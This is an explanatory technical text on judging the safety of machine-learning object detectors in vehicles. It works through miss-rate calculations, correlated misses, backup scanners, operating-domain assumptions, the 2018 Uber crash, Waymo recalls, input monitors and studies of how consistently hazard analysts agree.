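They cautiously assume that there is a stopped car at every junction and that 14 misses always lead to a crash. This leaves the probability of the misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if misses are independent and the detector misses the car in a share $q$ of frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is at most

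$$\sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l}\, q^l (1-q)^{55-l}$$

Salay and colleagues measured $q$ separately for crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and for all others. To allow for sampling error, they put an upper limit on $q$ into the formula:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured $q$ | Upper limit on $q$ | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
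| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Only about 4 percent of scenes are crowded, but they contribute almost 90 percent of the calculated risk. The detector missed slightly fewer cars in these scenes than in others, and the upper limit on its miss rate there is high only because the test had just 67 crowded frames. Collecting more of these frames would probably lower the calculated risk with less effort than improving the detector.

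The final result, $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$, is a probability for each tenth of a second. It amounts to one crash in about 10,000 approaches to a junction, or one every 5,000 kilometres if junctions are 500 metres apart. That would be far too many for a real car. The figure is an upper limit based on cautious assumptions, so the true rate could be much lower, but the calculation doesn't show that this detector is safe.

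A tracker also helps only with objects that the detector has already found, so it cannot help if the factory's network has never detected a crouching worker. Suppose the network processes ten frames a second and the vehicle moves 0.15 metres between frames. In the earlier example, the vehicle brakes 2.0 metres from a person and needs 1.6 metres to stop on a dry floor. It can therefore detect the worker at most two frames late and still stop in time. On the oily floor, where it needs 1.9 metres, a delay of even one frame is too long unless the scanner intervenes.

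### Working back from the braking distance

Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that a car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive requirements for the car's detector. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify people on or within a metre of the crossing. It must also detect each person in at least four out of five frames and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

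The 50-metre requirement assumes a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h each second. At that rate the car would stop in three seconds and about 25 metres, so the requirement leaves room for a delay. But the car that Salay and colleagues analyzed brakes comfortably at only 2 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h it would need about 69 metres to stop, so detecting people at 50 metres would be too late. A team that copies a detection distance from another project therefore needs to check what braking rate it assumes.

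Gauerhof and colleagues trained a network on a public collection of street videos and measured its miss rate, averaged over several levels of false alarms. For all pedestrians at least 50 pixels high, it was 29 percent. The detailed results for people in full view show how little this average says about a particular use:

| Height in the image | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% |
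| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.5% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.8% |

A car that must react to distant people depends on the top rows, where the network is at its worst. The factory vehicle depends on the bottom row, because a worker 2 metres from its camera is 425 pixels high. (A network trained for the factory would have different miss rates, but the team would still need to look at the sizes that matter for braking.)

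The videos mostly show people much closer than 50 metres, so they are unsuitable for testing the requirement. Gauerhof and colleagues also could not test the limit of one missed frame in five, because they lacked software to evaluate whole sequences.

Hawkins similarly works backwards. The team decides how many missed stop signs it can accept per 1,000 miles, estimates how many signs the car will pass, and derives the acceptable miss rate per sign. It then considers how many frames the car's decision software needs to recognise a sign, and arrives at a requirement to detect signs in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres.

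Hawkins also allows a false detection in up to 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, a car that reacted to each frame separately could brake for an imaginary sign as often as about every three seconds. The limit makes sense only because the decision software combines frames before it acts.

### Weighing errors by distance and motion

Analyzing every driving situation separately takes a lot of work. A cheaper approach is to score all of a detector's errors together but give the dangerous ones more weight. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply two numbers for each missed object: its *criticality*, meaning how necessary it is to detect the object, and the severity of a possible collision. For vehicles, criticality depends partly on the time to collision, $T$, in seconds:

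$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(T - 2.5)}}$$

Criticality is nearly 1 for a vehicle one second from a collision and nearly 0 for one four seconds away. Vehicles that would pass close by or that approach from behind can also be critical. Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so they get a criticality of 1 whenever the car is closer than the distance they could walk in four seconds, usually 5 to 6 metres. The overall score gives the worst error 16 times the weight of most others, so that one dangerous miss still affects the score noticeably when many other detections are good.

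The factory's team would have to adapt both numbers. As defined, the zone around a pedestrian shrinks to nothing when a worker kneels in one place, so it needs a minimum size. The severity formula comes from road accidents. For a 40-year-old hit at the factory vehicle's speed, it gives a 14 percent probability of serious injury, and the method predicts no harm because that is below its 50 percent threshold. The formula also leaves out the risk that a slow but heavy vehicle can crush someone against a rack.

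Weighting errors by their relevance to safety can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), several detectors did much better on a safety score than on ordinary measures in a rural scene. The scene had only two objects, and the detectors mostly missed the one that was too far away to matter.

A more recent study compares such measures with collisions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give more weight to errors that make an object seem farther away than it is, because a car may then brake too late. They applied this idea to a detector that uses a car's laser sensor, with and without help from sensors beside the road:

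| Sensors | Ordinary score | Safety-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Car only | 56.98 | 55.09 |
| Car and roadside | 67.49 | 55.76 |

The roadside sensors improve the ordinary score by more than 10 points but the safety-weighted score by less than 1. They help the car find more objects, but the combined system often places those objects slightly too far away.

Liao and colleagues also changed the training of SparseDrive, a system that detects objects and plans a car's path, so that errors on the near side of an object counted more. The ordinary detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46, but the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. A team that chose between the two versions by ordinary score would have picked the one with more collisions. The figures are averages over ten training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed. The collisions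 occurred only in computer tests on recorded data.

In earlier simulations by the same group, a combined safety score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. The combined score is the average of a standard score and a safety-weighted one, which had correlations of 0.806 and 0.814 on their own. The safety-weighted score alone was hardly better than the standard one, which is a good reason to use both kinds of measure instead of replacing one with the other.

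### Misses in successive frames

All the calculations that combine frames depend on how misses are related. If $M_i$ means that the network misses a person in frame $i$, the probability of missing the person in $k$ frames in a row is

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_k \mid M_1,\dots,M_{k-1})$$

This product equals $q^k$ only if every factor is $q$, which means the misses are independent. Misses are often not independent, for the reason given in the example of the crouching worker.

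Suppose the network misses 90 percent of people in only 1 percent of frames, but misses the other 10 percent, who are crouching or half hidden, in 80 percent of frames. The average miss rate is 8.9 percent. For nine frames in a row, the simple formula and the correct calculation give

$$0.089^9 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-10} \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.01^9 + 0.1 \times 0.8^9 \approx 0.013$$

The network misses more than 1% of people nine times in a row, although the simple formula puts the chance of this near zero. The 1% figure still assumes that the misses are independent for any one person. Differences between people can only make the simple formula underestimate repeated misses, because the average of $q^k$ is never smaller than the $k$-th power of the average of $q$.

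Salay and colleagues acknowledge that errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a car's reflective paint will continue for as long as the car is in view. They therefore recommend a separate calculation for unusual cars. If all the misses in their ordinary scenes came from cars that the detector never recognises, the probability of a dangerous sequence could be as high as the per-frame limit of 6.7 percent, nearly 6,000 times their figure.

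The 95 percent requirement in the stop-sign example has the same weakness. A network that misses each sign in one of every 20 frames would meet it, and a car could tolerate such gaps. But a network that detects 19 signs perfectly and never detects the twentieth would also meet it, if all the signs are in view for the same length of time. To tell these networks apart, a team should record the longest run of missed frames for each sign or person as well as the total number of misses.

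Combining frames also takes time. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that workers walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. At ten frames a second, if the network doesn't find a worker until the ninth frame, the worker may have moved 1.3 metres closer to the robot arm since the first frame.

### A backup with the same blind spot

The factory's network misses 149 people a year. Suppose, cautiously, that each of these misses lasts until the vehicle is too close to stop. If the laser scanner fails once in 10,000 demands, and its failures have nothing to do with the network's, the number of misses that nothing stops is

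$$149 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 0.015 \text{ a year}$$

or about one in 67 years. But the scanner can work perfectly and still not measure the person. Scanners of this kind often measure in a single flat plane near the floor, so a worker who leans out of a rack at chest height may be outside the field. If $f$ is the scanner's failure rate and $g$ is the share of missed people outside its field, the number becomes

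$$149 \times \big(g + (1-g)f\big)$$

If $g$ is 1 percent, the figure is about 1.5 a year, a hundred times as high. A scanner that fails a tenth as often would reduce it only from 1.505 to 1.491. A second scanner at chest height would help much more.

The team also can't estimate $g$ from people in general. Detectors have more trouble with people whose legs are hidden, and a scanner near the floor detects people by their legs. The people the network misses may therefore be outside the scanner's field more often than other people.

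The fallback that Kurzidem and colleagues chose for unusual poses has a similar limitation. It is a conventional program, used alongside their network, that detects motion in the camera images. It doesn't learn from examples, so a lack of crouching workers in a training set can't affect it. But one of the poses they mention is a person lying on the floor, and both programs could miss someone who has fainted beside the robot arm and isn't moving. The two programs also share their cameras, so a failed lamp could affect both. Three cameras at different angles help when a box hides a worker from one of them, but not when the whole hall is dark.

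An independent control must also act in time. The scanner must detect people from farther away than the vehicle's longest stopping distance (1.9 metres, on the oily floor) plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage.

### Evidence and reasons for doubt

Bloomfield and colleagues want safety engineers to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be wrong or poorly supported. For example, a team might claim that the scanner stops the vehicle for everyone the network misses. A trial in which the vehicle hit a dummy would contradict that claim. If the team found that every successful trial used an upright dummy on a clean floor, that would only weaken the support for it. The team would then need to repeat the trials with leaning dummies and oil on the floor, or make a narrower claim.

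A factory cannot collect enough evidence to support some claims. The team would need about 30,000 successful demands to support a scanner failure rate of one in 10,000, by the rule of thumb for tests without failures. At 149 missed people a year, this would take about 200 years. The team would have to rely on the manufacturer's failure data and on tests with artificial targets, neither of which would measure how many real people are outside the field.

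In Hawkins's example, independent testers include difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. They also increase artificial haze until the network fails its requirement, which happens above a level of 0.5. Increasing the haze is useful because it shows where the network's limit is, not just that it passed. But Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, and this limit doesn't show how well a human would do in the same conditions. The team would need to show people the same images and check that the artificial haze resembles real fog.

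Kurzidem and colleagues similarly write that mean average precision obscures safety-critical errors. They recommend using absolute numbers of misses and false alarms and searching for systematic errors. For now, much of that search requires people to look through the failed frames one by one.

### Three flaws at the factory

The five questions lead to different verdicts for the coarse detection grid, the decision threshold of 0.5 and the shortage of visitors in the training images:

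| Question | Coarse grid | Threshold of 0.5 | Few visitors in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change outputs here? | Yes, for distant people | Yes, for people with low scores | Yes, about 50 misses a year |
| Does the error last? | Only until the person is closer | Often, if the person stays half hidden | Often for the whole encounter |
| Can the action cause harm? | No, the vehicle still has room to stop | Yes | Yes |
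| Does the scanner intervene? | Not needed | Usually | Usually, but perhaps not in 0.5 cases a year |
| What evidence is needed? | Misses counted by distance | Scores of people in difficult positions | Scanner tests with visitors |
| Verdict | Not safety-critical at this speed | Safety-critical, so lower it | Safety-critical until tests show otherwise |

The conclusion about the grid still assumes that the network finds people in time to brake. The team should also test this with partly hidden people, because they look small even at close range. If a pallet hides all but the top half metre of a worker 5 metres away, the visible part is 50 pixels high, the same as a whole person at 17 metres. If the network still missed such a worker at 2 metres, the grid could contribute to an injury after all.

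The threshold is the easiest of the three to fix. The team can rerun the existing test with a threshold of 0.01 and count how many of the missed people the vehicle would now stop for. It should also count the extra false stops. The scanner would prevent most injuries even at the old threshold, but the team has little reason to rely on it for an error they can remove in an afternoon.

The visitor bias is harder to judge. If 1 percent of the visitors the network misses are outside the scanner's field, about one visitor every two years will meet a vehicle that neither system stops. Some of these visitors will step aside and avoid injury. But the 1 percent is an assumption, and visitors who don't know the route may stand in places where staff never would. Training the network on more images of visitors should reduce misses, and scanner trials with volunteers would show how many of the remaining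 missed visitors the scanner also fails to detect. Until the team has the images and the trial results, it could keep visitors off the route while the vehicle is running.

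## How does the verdict depend on the environment?

The factory's team judged the coarse detection grid harmless at the vehicle's current speed and estimated the danger to visitors from current visitor numbers. A manager can change the speed or the number of visitors without telling the people who trained the network, and a correct verdict can then become wrong even though the software hasn't changed.

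### From a component's behaviour to safety

Eunsuk Kang's lecture slides, which share the title *Safety* with the textbook chapter, separate three things that are easy to confuse. A *requirement* is a condition that must hold in the world, for example that a car always keeps a minimum distance from the car ahead. A *specification* describes what the software does, such as braking or accelerating according to its sensor readings. An *environment assumption* is a statement about the world outside the system on which a safety judgement relies. Kang's assumptions are that the engine works and that the sensors measure the other car correctly. The specification ensures the requirement only if the assumptions are true:

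$$\text{assumptions} \;\wedge\; \text{specification} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{requirement}$$

If an assumption is false, the safety verdict is no longer justified, but that doesn't prove the system is dangerous. The car may still keep its distance, but the engineers no longer have an argument that it will. The textbook chapter *Safety* warns that even with a formal proof about software, accidents can still happen if the assumptions about its surroundings are wrong.

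Suppose the factory also runs a small tool cart with the same network and a simpler laser scanner, which stops the cart for anything within 1.5 metres. The cart takes $t = 0.2$ seconds to react and brakes at $a = 1$ m/s². From a speed $v$ it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
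| 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |

When the cart travels at 1 m/s, the scanner's field is more than twice as long as it needs to be. If the factory doubles the speed to 2 m/s, the field is 0.9 metres too short, although the scanner works as well as before. If a person were standing 1.5 metres away, the cart would hit them at about 1.3 m/s, faster than its old top speed. The field is long enough only for speeds up to about 1.5 m/s.

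Even the verdict at 1 m/s depends on the assumption, not shown in the table, that the person is standing still. The cart takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and a worker who approaches it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 metres in that time. The field would then have to be 2.6 metres long. Most people who walk towards a cart see it and step aside, but a worker walking backwards with a pallet truck might not.

### More visitors, same network

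The large vehicle's network misses 0.1 percent of staff and 5 percent of visitors. Suppose the factory introduces guided tours, and visitors rise from 1 to 20 percent of the 100,000 encounters a year:

| Visitors' share | Staff missed | Visitors missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 50 | 149 |
| 20% | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |

The total is more than seven times as high, although the network performs as well as before on each group. If 1 percent of the missed people are outside the scanner's field, as in the earlier estimate, the number of people neither system stops for rises from about 1.5 to 11 a year.

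The National Academies give a medical example of the same effect, an imaging system that is trained at a university hospital and then used at one with very different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

At the factory, each additional percentage point of visitors adds 49 misses a year. If the team can accept 200 misses a year, visitors may make up about 2 percent of encounters. A 2 percent limit is more useful in a safety file than "few visitors" because someone can check it.

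### Operational design domains and triggering conditions

A system's operational design domain documents some assumptions as limits on use. Under the US transport department's 2016 policy, the domain should include at least the speed range, the types of road, the geographic area and environmental conditions such as weather. The vehicle's domain might be one hall with a dry floor and working lamps, and a top speed of 1.5 m/s.

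A written limit still has to be enforced. A speed limiter can keep the vehicle below 1.5 m/s, but the team relies on somebody to notice oil on the floor. The domain's definition also leaves many assumptions unstated, especially about how people behave inside it.

ISO 21448, the car safety standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, addresses dangers inside the system's operating domain through *triggering conditions*. These are specific conditions of a scenario that set off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, such as dark overalls in an unlit aisle. The term also covers conditions that leave a system unable to cope with foreseeable misuse.

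Declaring dim aisles outside the operating domain protects the worker in dark overalls only if the team also keeps the vehicle out of those aisles. ISO 21448 also separates hazardous scenarios that engineers know about from those they don't. A team can test the known scenarios directly but has to search for the unknown ones, for example through varied trials and operating records.

### Expected exposure or the worst case

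An analyst can weight each condition by how often it occurs, as ISO 26262 does with its exposure classes, or consider the worst condition that could arise, as in STPA's definition of a hazard. The National Academies suggest an approach between these two. Developers would keep the risk tolerable over a whole range of possible distributions. Leaving severity aside, let $p(s)$ be the share of encounters in condition $s$, $r(s)$ the miss rate in that condition, and $P$ the range of distributions under consideration. The three quantities are then

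$$\sum_s p(s)\,r(s) \qquad\qquad \max_s\, r(s) \qquad\qquad \max_{p\in P}\, \sum_s p(s)\,r(s)$$

For the factory vehicle, they give these miss rates:

| Judged by | Visitors 1% | Visitors 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected exposure | 0.149% | 1.08% |
| Worst case | 5% | 5% |
| Range, with visitors from 0 to 20% | 1.08% | 1.08% |

Expected exposure is suitable for deciding what to fix first because it reflects how many people a flaw affects. But the result depends on the accuracy of the 1 percent estimate, and people may not update that estimate when the tours begin.

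A worst-case judgement doesn't depend on the visitor count, but for the same reason it doesn't change when misses rise sevenfold. It is also little help in setting priorities, since almost any miss could be fatal under bad enough conditions. The worst case is only the worst one the analyst thought of. A team that never considered someone on a ladder would leave that person out of either calculation.

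The range protects the team against changes it has foreseen, but it requires a more accurate network. To keep misses at 149 a year with 20 percent visitors, the network could miss only about 0.35 percent of visitors instead of 5 percent. The National Academies warn that a single solution designed for every distribution may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. They expect better results from systems that adapt, for instance by switching between models. The factory could adapt more simply by running the vehicle slowly during tours.

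### A pedestrian away from the crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the software's design as well as the crash.

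The automated driving system's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was then about 107 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph. Braking from that speed at the system's limit of 7 m/s² takes about 28 metres, plus some distance while the braking force builds up, so the car had enough room to stop.

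The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, but discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had continuously recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB nevertheless found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

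The crash happened inside the approved domain. Uber allowed its system to drive on mapped urban roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather. The software enforced the route limit, and operators were responsible for observing the others. None of these limits ruled out encountering people who cross between junctions, and Uber knew that this happened. Its test operators told investigators that they encountered such people, and the company trained operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated this risk. Uber would have identified it by considering either expected exposure or the worst case, since such crossings were not rare and a collision at 45 mph could easily be fatal.

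Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then. That many trips without a death are compatible with a rate of one death in about 17,000 trips, by the rule of thumb for tests without failures. Human operators were also on board and could take over, so the trips don't show how safe the software was alone.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

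The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The software's limits could have been judged tolerable only if the operator was attentive, and Uber had no effective way to ensure that she was.

### A pole without a kerb

Six years later, a driverless car from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The car was empty, and the collision injured nobody. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur if four conditions were true together:

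- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The low score is therefore only one of the four conditions. Waymo does not define the score in the report, but the score presumably estimates how much damage a collision would do. Waymo also does not claim that its software gave low scores to poles in general.

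Several of the four conditions tend to occur together, since an alley can easily have no kerb, little space for pulling over and a pole at the edge of the lane. Multiplying their four small probabilities would therefore underestimate how often all four occur together.

Waymo updated both the software and the map in all 672 affected cars. It said the map update added missing hard edges near poles so that the map would meet its own specifications. The software had apparently relied on map information that wasn't always there. Correcting the map could have prevented the Phoenix collision even with the old software.

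The repair covered poles and similar permanent objects, but fixing one triggering condition is little evidence that no others remain. Collisions with other obstacles led to a separate recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness when the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation in May 2024.

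### Floods and closed lanes in 2026

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads, where entering deep water can make a car lose control. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the car detected the water but responded incorrectly.

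While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It applied these restrictions to all 3,791 recalled cars on the day of the event. Restricting where and when a system operates is often the fastest way to control risk, but it works only if the operator can tell when the excluded conditions are present.

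Temporary road works make this difficult. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway sections. NHTSA noted that the cars could continue through them at speed, and that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. It also mentions measures to identify "pre-planned construction zones", but a list of planned works cannot include a lane that the police close after an accident.

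Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo restricted its cars' operation on 6 November, recorded three more cases on 9 November and added further restrictions over the next two days. None of the 11 cases caused a collision or injury. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

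The National Academies give a general reason why restricting a system to a defined domain can fail. Ideally, the system would detect that it is leaving its domain and refuse to operate. But if it relies on a learned component to detect this, that component makes errors too. For example, a car that cannot recognise a row of cones as a closure cannot tell that it has left a domain defined as "open lanes only".

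### Recording assumptions and reopening the verdict

An assumption that exists only in an analyst's head disappears when the analyst changes jobs. The factory's team could keep a table with every assumption, what depends on it, and the events that require a new judgement:

| Assumption | What depends on it | How to check it | What reopens the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors are at most 2% of encounters | No more than about 200 misses a year | Regular counts along the route | Guided tours, an open day, a new site |
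| The cart drives at 1 m/s or less | The scanner's 1.5-metre field is long enough | Speed log and brake tests | A higher speed limit, heavier loads, new tyres |
| The scanner is in place and working | Low safety ratings for the network | Self-test before each shift | Somebody moves, mutes or removes it |
| The network is the version the team tested | All measured miss rates | Version number at start-up | Retraining, a new threshold, a new camera |

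Each event needs an owner who can stop the change until the team has reviewed it. The person who raises the cart's speed limit probably works in production and has never seen the safety file. A software lock that requires the safety engineer's approval is more reliable than an instruction in a manual.

Checking assumptions can also give an earlier warning than counting accidents. The vehicle has about 400 encounters on a working day. Normally four of these are with visitors, but during tours 80 would be, and one day's count would reveal the change. Even at the higher rate, a month might pass before the scanner also fails to detect a missed person, and that person could be badly hurt.

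Retraining should prompt a review of the verdict even when average accuracy improves, because two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly on unusual inputs. Changes elsewhere in the software can matter just as much. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had earlier added a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The problem appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus.

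Anyone who judged the old feature safe would have relied on the old predictions, whether or not they wrote that down. Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, soon after the update's broad release, and reported no collisions. It had updated every affected car by 17 November. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

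Teams can easily mistake the removal of a risk control for an efficiency measure. In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew of its test cars from two operators to one because a new tablet had simplified the second operator's note-taking and because the company could then run more cars. The second operator's formal task was to annotate events, so a review of that task alone might have found nothing wrong with the change. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and explicitly assigned the second to watch the road as well.

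Kang's slides recommend redoing the safety case and its evidence whenever the system changes. Repeating everything for each software release would take a great deal of work, which a good table helps limit. Retraining the network invalidates the measured miss rates but not the cart's stopping distance. Raising the cart's speed invalidates the stopping distance but leaves the miss rates valid, unless motion blur makes people harder to detect.

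### What input monitors miss

Some systems include a monitor that compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. This can catch a dirty lens or a failed lamp, but it is unlikely to catch the guided tours, because the training data already contain a few visitors without vests. The tours increase the number of these visitors, which the monitor can't detect by checking images one at a time.

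*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) tested methods that compare whole groups of images. The researchers simulated changes in the mix of patients and in image quality, using 130,486 pictures of the retina. The best method needed about 1,000 images to detect every simulated change in image quality or in the share of patients with other diseases. With 30,000 training images, it detected a change in the share of men and women only 79 percent of the time. When the new images were of worse quality than any in the original data, about 150 were enough to detect the change.

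The factory's change would probably be among the easier ones to notice, because visitors without vests are easy to see. A simple count would be easier still. But Koch and colleagues point out that people often do not measure or even know the characteristic that matters. If the network were bad at detecting people who carry long boxes, and nobody had noticed, nobody would be counting those people.

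An alarm also doesn't show whether the change is harmful. In the same study, the eye-disease model found 82 percent of serious cases among patients with other diseases and 58 percent among those without. A hospital that received more patients with other diseases would trigger the alarm even though the model would miss a smaller share of serious cases. To find out whether a change is harmful, the team still has to measure errors on correctly labelled new images, which takes longer than comparing the images.

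Monitors that look for unfamiliar objects can also miss them because, as the National Academies explain, deep networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. If every person in the training images stands upright, the network may have learned nothing that distinguishes postures. A monitor that relies on the network's internal features could then treat a crouching worker as familiar. Developers can test a monitor on unfamiliar examples they have held back, but the result applies to operation only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar cases the system will encounter, which nobody can check before deployment.

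False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose conditions in the hall fall outside the vehicle's domain in one of every 1,000 working hours. If a monitor catches 95 percent of those hours and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others, workers will get about ten false alarms for each correct one and may start to ignore the monitor.

Several of the assumptions in the table could also fail without making the camera's images look unusual, for instance if the scanner is missing, the load is heavier or the brakes are worn. The team needs separate checks for these, such as the scanner's self-test and regular brake tests.

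Monitors are more useful when the system can respond to an alarm with little disruption. The National Academies advise systems to act more cautiously when they are uncertain, for example by slowing down to get a better look. The tool cart could drive at 2 m/s on routes where a longer-range sensor confirms that nobody is near, and slow to 1 m/s when there is any doubt. At the lower speed, the short scanner field is long enough for the cart to stop before it reaches a person who is standing still, regardless of the network's output.

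### Reusing a component from another context

A component that worked well elsewhere comes with evidence, but the evidence depends on the conditions in which its developers collected it. Suppose the factory's supplier advertises its detector with the measured miss rate of 0.149 percent, and an airport buys it for a luggage vehicle. If 90 percent of the people in the terminal are passengers without vests, the rate to expect is

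$$0.1 \times 0.1\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 4.51\%$$

which is about 30 times the advertised figure. The supplier's measurement was correct for the factory, but the airport has a different mix of people.

The airport could have made this calculation before buying if the supplier had published separate miss rates for each group. Even those rates might not hold at the airport, because the factory's visitors were adults on foot, while passengers include small children, wheelchair users and people half hidden behind luggage. The airport's cameras may also hang at a different height, and its polished floors produce reflections that the factory's concrete did not.

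A buyer should ask for the test results and the list of assumptions behind them, then compare each assumption with conditions at the new site. The old evidence may be enough where an assumption still holds. If an assumption fails, the buyer can test again, restrict the vehicle's use or add a risk control. If the supplier has no such list, the buyer cannot tell which old results still apply, and the safest course is to treat the detector as untested.

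## Do different analysts reach the same verdict?

If the factory gave a second safety team the same vehicle, floor plan and test results, that team might find different hazards or rate the same ones differently. Researchers have rarely tested how often this happens. Two of the most informative experiments concern hospital antibiotics and a driverless passenger pod, and neither included a flaw in a model or a dataset.

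### Two hospital teams

In 2009, two teams (14 people in total) from hospitals in the same English NHS trust each did a failure mode and effects analysis of how staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 ways it could fail, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed markedly, so they prioritized different problems.

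The small overlap suggests that both lists were far from complete. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same calculation gives a total of

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147$$

possible failures. The teams found 83 different ones between them, which would leave about 64 that neither team found. This is only a rough estimate. Obvious failures tend to end up on both lists, which makes the formula underestimate the total. If the teams described the same failure in different words, the overlap looks too small and the estimate is too high.

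Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the two teams' lists against incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Comparing the two lists would not have revealed this gap, because it was in both.

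The teams also rated failures as more severe and more frequent than staff had recorded in incident reports. They gave most of the matching failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10, while staff had recorded no harm or minor harm. The reports are an imperfect standard, because staff don't report every mistake and already know how the case ended when they file a report. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst. They found no significant correlation between the two sets of scores, but the sample was tiny. The correlation for probability was 0.77, and a value that high normally fails a significance test only when there are very few pairs of scores.

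### Car safety experts with and without rules

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, tested whether explicit rules make ratings under ISO 26262 more consistent. All twelve participants had experience of car safety assessments, and eight were specialists in the field. They worked in three groups of four and rated the same two events in each of four rounds, with 25 minutes per round. Both events involved a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. Before the third round, the researchers gave the groups tables for choosing severity and controllability ratings from details such as speed and distance.

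| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

In the second round, one group decided that the collision needed no special safety measures, while the other two decided it needed the second-highest level. The rules didn't help at first. Although the groups had the same members in rounds two and three, they agreed less once they had the rules.

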